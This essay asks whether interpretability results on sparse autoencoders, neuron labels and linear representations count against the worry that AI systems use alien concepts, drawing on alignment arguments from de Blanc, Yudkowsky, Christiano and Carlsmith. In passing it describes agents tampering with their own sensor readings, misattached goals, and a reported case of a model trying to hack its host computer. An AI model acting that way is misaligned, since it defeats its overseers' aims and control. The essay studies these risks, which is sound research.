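# Do human-like representations in neural networks count against the worry that AI will think in alien concepts?

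## What is the worry about alien concepts, and what would count against it?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend. Some researchers have long argued that this will be hard because of the concepts such systems will think in. People divide the world into categories such as dogs, debts, promises and illnesses, and there is no obvious reason why a system that learns from data would use the same ones. If it uses different ones, these researchers argue, nobody will be able to read its thoughts or tie its goals to what people value.

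Researchers have since looked inside trained networks and found much that people can recognise. The argument conflates at least four claims, so these findings may count against some of them but not others.

### How a network comes to have concepts nobody chose

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. To train a language model, engineers run a program that gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the rule for shifting the weights, but not what any particular weight ends up doing.

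The interpretability researcher Chris Olah often describes such systems as grown more than built, according to his Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast them with older software in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained what every number in it meant.

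When a trained network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. That list, treated as a vector, is the network's representation of the input. A feature is a component of the representation that responds to some property of the input. Sometimes a feature is a single artificial neuron. Amodei describes an image model with a neuron that detects cars, based partly on whether the wheel-detecting neurons below it are active. Most neurons don't correspond to a single concept, because a network can use combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread".

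An ontology here means the set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world. Researchers have to infer a model's ontology from the features they can measure. A feature that responds to every cat in a test set might be tracking cats or fur, and researchers can only tell which by testing further cases.

### Goals that lose their referents

The worry is older than modern language models. An early form of it was about what happens to an agent's goal when its model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world as the agent's own model describes it. Suppose the agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its model, taken from classical physics, describes temperature in terms of how atoms move. The agent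 then switches to a quantum model. If the new model contains no atoms, the old rule has nothing to apply to, a problem de Blanc called an ontological crisis.

One way to avoid the problem is to state the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc rejected this because people want changes in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those changes. The agent might find it easier to tamper with the readings than to make the changes.

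De Blanc instead proposed translating between the models. If U is the utility function on the states of the old model, O₀, the agent needs a map φ from each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over states of O₀. It can then score a new state by translating it back and applying U, which gives the composite function U∘φ. A good φ allows either model to be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of sensor readings should also match. De Blanc measured the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and wrote a program to search for the maps that minimized the total.

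He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. The agent then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which matches common sense.

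The example is an easy case for the method, though, because the agent's sensors pick out the right-hand end in both models, so the agent can still identify what it wants after the change. No sensor detects honesty or wellbeing in this way. De Blanc himself described the method as ad hoc and said it was not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, gives an example of a goal whose label is later lost. Someone wants a machine that will turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and the machine's model treats carbon atoms as primitives, meaning objects without parts. Each atom appears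 as a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens.

Then experiments show that atoms have nuclei. A sensible person who wanted more diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would carry on as before. The Arbital entry calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. Without one, the outcome depends on how the machine forms hypotheses. If it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation of the new data is that an enormous computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer universe, and nobody can predict what it would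 do in the real one.

So an agent can fail either by adopting a better model that leaves its goal undefined, as de Blanc's agent does, or by keeping a false model in which its goal is still well defined, as the diamond machine does.

Rebinding also requires deciding what the goal should cover. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The original goal can't settle whether it counts as carbon, because the original model didn't include neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, since once a mind turns out to have parts, someone has to decide how much to care about things that have only some of them.

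The programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still not know where to find it in the machine's model. For systems that learn, this problem matters more than the dramatic case of new physics. The place to look may also change, because a learning system may find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it revises its physics. Ontology identification is the general problem of tying a goal to the right things in the world when the system's concepts are unknown or may change.

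A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the difficulty comes from the toy example itself, since nobody would build a real system by writing out a model of the world and pointing to the diamonds in it. The commenter argued that a system that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same learning to work out what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. This is a good objection, and language models have made it stronger, since they learn "diamond" from text without anyone defining carbon for them. The commenter granted that getting an agent to care about things in the world at all is a real problem. For learned systems, then, the question is whether anything the system has learned corresponds to the human concept, and whether its goals use it.

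### "Utterly alien"

Yudkowsky gave the bleakest answer in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, he wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and called such an AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He wrote that nobody knew what it was thinking, partly because its matrices are opaque and partly because whatever lies behind them would very likely not translate into human thought even if people could see it.

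The item asserts this without arguing for it. Del Rivo's *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three possible reasons to believe it. There may be many ways to divide the world into concepts, with ours reflecting human needs and brains. There may be more useful concepts than ours, which a system under pressure to perform would find. And the world may be very unlike our picture of it, so that a more accurate model would move away from ours. Del Rivo thinks a capable system is unlikely to drift from human concepts of dogs and tables once it has them, since there may be no better way to tell what is a dog. But he expects new and strange concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own.

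Specialists disagreed about item 33 from the start. It was among the items that most divided the eight researchers who gave their views in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Of the four comments on it, one expressed agreement, for highly intelligent AI, two described the matter as unclear, and one expressed disagreement on the ground that the natural abstraction hypothesis is probably true. This is the idea that the world has summaries which many kinds of mind will learn to use. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky was "wildly overconfident" on this point. Christiano argued that AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people, and might do science by a process that people would recognise.

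### Four claims

The worry comes apart into these claims:

1. Opacity: people cannot read the system's concepts.
2. Difference: the system's concepts are not ours.
3. No counterpart: human values have no stable counterpart among the system's concepts.
4. No attachment: the system's goals will not attach to that counterpart, even if it exists.

Opacity depends on the reader's tools as well as on the network. An undeciphered script may record something as ordinary as grain deliveries, and failing to read a network is likewise weak evidence that its contents are strange. Opacity would become less likely if researchers could tell from the activations alone what a system is computing, and then confirm it by intervening. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a small example. The research lab Transluce asked a language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and the model chose 9.11. Some of the strongly active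 components usually respond to dates and Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. When Transluce suppressed those components, the model answered correctly.

Named features and concept directions (directions in activation space along which a network encodes how strongly a concept is present) bear most directly on this claim. The evidence so far has weakened the claim but not ruled it out. Yudkowsky and Soares guess, without a calculation, that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go. The companies that make the leading models are in a fairly similar position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that they still did not know exactly how those models think. Some newer tools train a second model to put activations into plain English, but Astral Codex Ten points out that this second model is also a black box and tends to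 guess when it lacks the answer.

It is easy to collect biased evidence that networks use human-like concepts. If a team looks through thousands of features and publishes only the ones with English names, the published sample will look human even if the rest do not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes some comfort from the human-legible features found so far but warns of serious selection effects. A better test would measure how much of a network's computation the recognisable features account for, and whether they sort odd cases as people do. Convergence between separately trained networks also helps, because it suggests that the data or the world constrains which concepts a network learns. But networks could agree with one another and still differ from us, so we also need direct comparisons with human judgements and human brains.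 Given Del Rivo's distinction, a match on dogs is only weak evidence of a match on concepts in physics, and even weaker evidence of a match on concepts such as justice.

The claim is that human values have no stable counterpart in the system, so a feature that responds to passages about kindness proves little against it. The claim becomes less likely if researchers can find a representation that sorts unfamiliar cases as people would on reflection, holds up when someone searches for inputs to fool it, and survives further learning. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to doubt that any will: a superintelligent system would have options that nobody has dreamed of, and human concepts would fit them awkwardly at best. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains that if a faithful translation of a human concept into the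 system's terms were too long to fit inside the system, it could not even follow instructions reliably, because it could not represent what they mean. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. The relevant evidence comes from studies of value concepts and of systems that already outperform people in some domain.

None of this bears on attachment. In items 16 and 21 of his list, Yudkowsky explains that training corrects a false belief because it leads to bad predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training. His usual example is evolution, which selected people only for reproductive success and still produced people who use contraception. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict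 every drunk in a bar without becoming drunk herself. They use this to argue against the idea that a language model must come to resemble the people it imitates. But in doing so they concede a lot about concepts, because the actress needs an excellent grasp of what drunkenness is to make her predictions.

To make this fourth claim less likely, researchers would need evidence that the system chooses to act on its concept of honesty in situations unlike its training, when it has no sign that anyone is watching, and when a lie would score better. Showing that altering the representation of honesty changes the system's behavior would not be enough, because a system that used the concept only to predict people would also pass that test.

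A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Christiano thinks the case for alien minds is overconfident, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that training on a reward does not generally produce a system motivated by that reward, and that at some level of capability a very wide range of motives would look equally good in training. In a 2024 reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky also treated how to aim a system as a separate concern from whether its concepts overlap with ours.

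A little arithmetic shows what follows. For a system's goals to attach to human values, a counterpart of those values must exist in the system, and the goals must attach to it:

P(goals attach) = P(counterpart exists) × P(goals attach, given that it exists)

Evidence of shared concepts raises the first factor. Suppose it raises that factor from 0.3 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.1. The product then triples, from 0.03 to 0.09, but is still low. Raising it much further would take a separate argument that the evidence also raises the second factor.

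Carlsmith argues that a concept is more likely to shape what an AI system is motivated by if the system already has it when developers begin training the matching behaviour. Natural selection could not have aimed people at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, has to learn what "helpful" and "honest" mean early on, from human text, before developers train it to behave in those ways. Carlsmith grants that a system can know what a concept means and not care about it, so the argument establishes only a likelihood. If he is right, networks that have a concept before developers start rewarding the matching behaviour should extend that behaviour to new situations in line with the concept more often than networks that acquire it afterwards, which researchers could test.

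## Do the features found inside language models match human concepts?

Carlsmith's argument depends on a language model already having concepts such as honesty before developers start rewarding it for honest behaviour. To check this, researchers need a way to list the concepts in a trained network. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each broke the activations of a commercial language model into millions of features, and people could name many of them at a glance. At several points, however, the method favours features that people can name, so it is hard to tell how much of the match with human concepts comes from the method rather than the models. Some readers nonetheless took the results as near proof that the models think in human concepts.

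### Superposition

Single neurons are a poor place to look for human concepts, since many of them respond to things with no obvious connection. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different direction in activation space for each concept, with the directions overlapping a little.

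Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Their activations form a plane, in which five concepts can have directions spaced 72 degrees apart, with "dog", "apple" and "heart" next to one another in that order. Each concept's score is the dot product of the activations with its direction, and is meant to measure how strongly the concept is present. When only "dog" is present, at strength 1, it scores 1, its two neighbours score about 0.31 and the other two concepts score −0.81. A cut-off of 0.5 correctly picks out "dog" alone. When "dog" and "heart" are both present, each at strength 1, their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along "apple". "Apple" then scores 0.62, while "dog" and "heart" score only 0.19 each.

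The code therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in text. A network with thousands of neurons also has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, so they interfere much less. A neuron can also end up with several meanings without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that the concept directions may be perpendicular to one another but not line up with the neurons.

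### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study, whose own weights stay fixed. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic study, used this version. For an activation vector x, the first half of the autoencoder (the encoder) computes a strength for each feature i:

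fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The second half (the decoder) tries to rebuild x by adding up feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts e, b, c and d to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder does best when it rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

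The loss used to train the autoencoder has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the features it uses to reconstruct the activations are the concepts the model uses. They name the features afterwards by reading passages that activate them, or have another language model do this.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token (a word or piece of a word), and reconstructions from the active features accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

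The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Essentially all the inputs that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge. It also responded to the opening of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When the team held the feature at ten times its maximum strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

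Another feature, which responds to errors in computer code, is better evidence of an abstract concept. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function. These cases share no single word or symbol, so the feature seems to track something close to a programmer's concept of a bug.

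The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it came up in the text. The team estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working features. Careful labelling cannot fix this selection effect. A dictionary trained on ordinary text will mostly contain concepts that are common in that text, and it would probably miss a strange concept that the model used only in rare circumstances.

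In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reported a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss was just the reconstruction error. To see what the dictionary missed, they substituted the reconstructions for GPT-4's activations at one layer and ran the rest of the model as usual. The modified model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power.

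A more common score compares the damage from the replacement with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The same dictionary got 98.2 per cent on that score. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute figure, because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Nobody knows what share of GPT-4's concepts the dictionary found, and neither figure measures it.

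### "Pretty conclusive evidence"

That same month, a commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky called the two sets of results "pretty conclusive evidence" that Yudkowsky was wrong about alien concepts. The commenter wrote that most of the features were obvious to a human, and that this was unsurprising in models that had learned by predicting human text. The commenter added that extra concepts of a system's own would do no harm, as long as the system could describe human ones fairly briefly.

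Leo Gao, the GPT-4 paper's first author, replied that many people were "heavily overrating" how well humans could explain the features. Gao held that a label explains a feature only if a person could use it to predict when the feature fires and when it does not. Gao wrote that features generally failed this test even in the best dictionaries. People tend to look at the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and a feature that makes sense there can make no sense at lower strengths. A label can also be too broad. One neuron in GPT-2 that seemed to respond to the word "stop" actually responded to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop", and did not fire on most uses of the word. Other features fired on some words in financial news articles and not on others, for no reason anyone could find.

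Labeling a feature by the passages on which it fires most strongly can easily mislead. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 passages mention dogs. Researchers read the top twenty passages for each of three features, find that every passage is about dogs, and label all three features "dogs".

| What the feature tracks | Passages it fires on | Of these, about dogs | Dog passages it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | 100 | 0 |
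| Guide dogs | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Dogs, and weakly a jumble of other things | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The researchers could detect the guide-dog feature only by collecting passages about dogs and checking whether it fires on them, and the jumbled one only by reading its weak activations as well as its strong ones.

Anthropic's checks were much better at catching jumbled features than at catching overly broad labels. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well each feature's label fitted about 1,000 passages that activated the feature, whether weakly or strongly. The fit got worse as the activations got weaker. The researchers had chosen these features for being easy to interpret. They said it was harder to measure whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, and they left that to future work, apart from basic checks such as the Wikipedia translations.

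Gao and colleagues used simple word patterns as labels, and measured both how many of the predicted firings happened and how many of the actual firings the labels predicted. For one feature, 97 per cent of the predicted firings happened, but the label predicted only 56 per cent of all firings. For another, the figures were 6 and 5 per cent. These patterns are cruder than English descriptions, so the low scores are partly due to the labels.

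People who replied in the forum judged the results to be weak evidence about alien concepts. The reader who had called them conclusive accepted that they were preliminary, but pointed out that Claude's dictionary placed the Golden Gate Bridge near Alcatraz, San Francisco and tourist destinations, and said no one would expect that from an incredibly alien mind. I think this is better evidence than the labels, because an autoencoder's loss doesn't reward placing related features close together. But Anthropic's team chose which few neighbourhoods to describe.

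### Do different dictionaries agree?

If a dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, two dictionaries for the same model should list the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting values. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

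For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42 per cent of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. After nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other dictionaries.

Features that turned up in many runs tended to have more accurate labels, but some features that did not appear in a second dictionary were also easy to name. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to stray characters inside longer words. A good label therefore does not establish that a feature is a unit in the model itself. Agreement between dictionaries also varies with the method. Dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more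 than those that keep the k strongest features, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent agreement.

The size of the dictionary changes the features too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure", improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information. Some of these were narrower versions of a single feature in the smaller dictionary, and others combined several of its features.

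The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents a blue square by adding a "blue" direction to a "square" direction, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A dictionary with separate features for blue and square incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary instead has a single "blue square" feature pointing along the diagonal, the penalty is only √2λ, about 1.41λ, for an equally good reconstruction. A large dictionary may therefore learn a separate feature for every coloured shape, even if the model has no such concepts.

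Leask and colleagues split features into simpler pieces by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 features in a dictionary. It approximated each direction by combining an average of about four pieces from a set of 2,304, and accounted for 55 per cent of the variance. Given only descriptions of a feature's pieces, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

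The "Einstein" feature split into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A person would recognise all of these, but nobody thinks the initial letter is part of what it is to be Einstein. A model's concepts can therefore have recognisable labels and still be put together differently from human ones.

The entries in a dictionary depend partly on how researchers built it, so the share of entries labeled with human concepts is a poor estimate of how much of a model's ontology is human. This doesn't show that the models' concepts are alien, since two geographers can divide a country into different regions without either being wrong.

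### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the method on networks that could not have learned any concepts. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to tell words that had activated the feature from words that had not.

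Labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones in many settings, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

This is probably because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a labeller can name it. The label accurately describes the human-written text rather than anything the network has learned. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a model has human concepts.

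Heap and colleagues did find a difference that these scores don't capture. In the random networks, features in every layer tended to fire on one word or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to particular words, as one would expect if training had produced more abstract concepts. Claude's code-error feature fits this pattern, since it fires on cases that have no word in common. Features like that one provide the most useful evidence about shared concepts, but average label scores don't show how many there are.

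### Where the method stands in late 2026

By 2026 researchers had given up hope that sparse autoencoders alone would explain how models work. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use them for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers still use autoencoders routinely, though. Anthropic used one to investigate why its Claude Mythos Preview model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on.

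Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, studied what the dictionaries leave out. Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on the open model OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the dictionary's errors from the active features. The second network removed about 23 per cent of the error, so at least some of what looks like noise has structure. Claflin thinks this structure encodes how concepts combine, as when "surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". But nearly all the improvement came from weighted sums of features, which a much larger dictionary might have learned anyway, and the result comes from a single model.

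The interpretability company Goodfire complains instead that dictionaries break up concepts that models represent as curved shapes. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, part of a series from May 2026, explains that language models represent the months of the year as a loop, with December next to January. Each feature in a dictionary is a straight direction, so covering a curve takes many features, each of which fits only a small stretch.

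In one model, Goodfire found a curved surface of words arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire". The dictionary used 23 features to cover this surface. The features' automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", legal terms such as "Petitioner" and descriptions of the sides of triangles. It would be hard to guess from these labels that the model had arranged the words by rhyme, which is a human concept. Here the dictionary made the model look stranger than it was, so the dictionary's errors do not all favour the view that models think like people.

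On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that individual neurons make sense after all. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but now argues that it really detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests the label on cases where the neuron shouldn't fire as well as cases where it should.

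Cammarata extends the claim to language models. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes preliminary figures for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. These are for "neuron poles", which apparently means that a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. An estimated 90 per cent or so of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons developing offshoots of their original meaning during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

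As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning. The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the definition matters. If labellers can broaden a label to include any offshoot they manage to connect to it, almost every neuron will count as having one meaning, and the percentage will mostly measure how inventive the labellers are. The figures would be more convincing if other people could use the labels to predict the neurons' behaviour on new text.

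Even if the figures hold up, they are better evidence that people can read a network than that its concepts are the same as ours. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and says that neurons for feelings and social cues like this one are among the most common. Anyone can understand that description, but English has no word for the feeling, and few people would think to sort experiences that way. If many of a model's concepts are like this, then the model divides familiar human subject matter into much finer categories than people do. People could learn to understand those categories, but a goal defined in terms of them might still depend on distinctions that no person would draw.

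## What does it show that concepts are stored as directions?

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features, which people then try to name. Researchers can also start with a concept that people already have, such as truth or the Spanish language, and look for it in a network's activations. Often a single direction is enough to pick it out. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks generally store concepts this way.

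In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of the hypothesis that concepts are stored as directions. The strong form holds that directions are the best description of every concept, while the weak form holds this for only some. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

### What "linear" means

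Researchers use the word for at least three different claims. Let h be the vector of activations that an input produces.

- A linear probe can detect the concept. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations from labelled examples. A linear one computes only a weighted sum, w·h + b, and answers "present" if the result is above zero.
- Adding a vector can change the model's behaviour. Researchers replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and check whether the output shifts towards the concept. They call this steering.
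- Differences between paired examples are parallel. If two inputs differ only in the concept, subtracting one's activations from the other's gives a vector that points the same way for every such pair. In the standard example, "king" minus "queen" is roughly parallel to "man" minus "woman".

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and six words produce these activations:

| English | Activations | Spanish | Activations | Difference |
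|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 1) | perro | (1, 4) | (1, 3) |
| house | (4, 0) | casa | (5, 4) | (1, 4) |
| bread | (8, 2) | pan | (9, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 1) | Mean | (5, 4) | (1, 3) |

The three differences are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 between any two. A popular way to find a direction for "Spanish" is to subtract the mean activations of the non-Spanish words from those of the Spanish words, which gives v = (1, 3). To score a new word, researchers take the dot product of its activations with v. The point halfway between the two means scores 4.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 12, which can serve as the cut-off. A new word at (2, 4) scores 2 + 12 = 14, which is above the cut-off, so it counts as Spanish.

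The English word "bread" also scores 14, because v gives some weight to the first neuron, which mostly tracks what a word is about. A large value there can push an English word over the cut-off. A trained probe could separate the words perfectly by using only the second neuron, with w = (0, 1). But v is better for steering. Adding v to "dog" gives (1, 4), which is "perro", while adding three times w gives (0, 4), which matches none of the words. So the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the best one for changing it.

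*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of mathematical object. Suppose someone doubles every activation of the first neuron and adjusts the next layer so that the network computes the same function as before. The steering vector (1, 3) becomes (2, 3), because the differences between words' activations have doubled along that axis. But a probe with weights (1, 3) has to become (0.5, 3) to give the same scores. The angle between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units, and success with one doesn't establish that the other will work.

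### Why directions might form

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from how a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and it has a vector g(y) for each possible next word y. The probability it gives to y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so for any two words:

ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

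Some texts leave the gender of the next word open. If the odds of male to female in each such text don't depend on what else the word means, the left-hand side is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". The difference vectors for the two pairs must then have the same dot product with f(x) for every such text, so they are identical within the space that those text vectors span.

The odds rarely match so neatly in real text. Jiang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified part of the training task, that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the weights) makes the differences parallel even without matching odds. In their simulations, directions formed even when the relationships between concepts were randomly generated. This account doesn't require the concepts to be human ones, so any yes-or-no property that helps predict the next word could get a direction,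 whether or not people have a name for it.

On this account, enough training makes the differences perfectly parallel, but in real networks they usually fall short. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied why, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. Its inputs vary in shape and colour. They computed the direction from circles to squares once for red objects and once for blue ones, and took the cosine similarity between the two, α. At the end of training:

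α = (1 − √(rs)) / (1 + √(rs))

Here r measures how strongly the inputs depend on the combination of shape and colour, compared with how strongly they depend on shape alone, and s measures the same thing for the outputs the network has to learn. If r is 0.25 and s is 0.16, then √(rs) is 0.2 and α is about 0.67. If the required outputs depend on shape in the same way for both colours, s is 0 and α is 1, whatever the value of r. So in this model, a concept gets a consistent direction when the required outputs depend on it in a consistent way.

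The value of α matters because researchers want to use a probe in situations it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues showed that a probe trained on red objects misclassifies blue ones at a rate of about Φ(−mα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m depends on how far apart the blue shapes are relative to their spread. When m is 2, the error rate is about 2 per cent if α is 1, 16 per cent if α is 0.5, and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, if α is 0.

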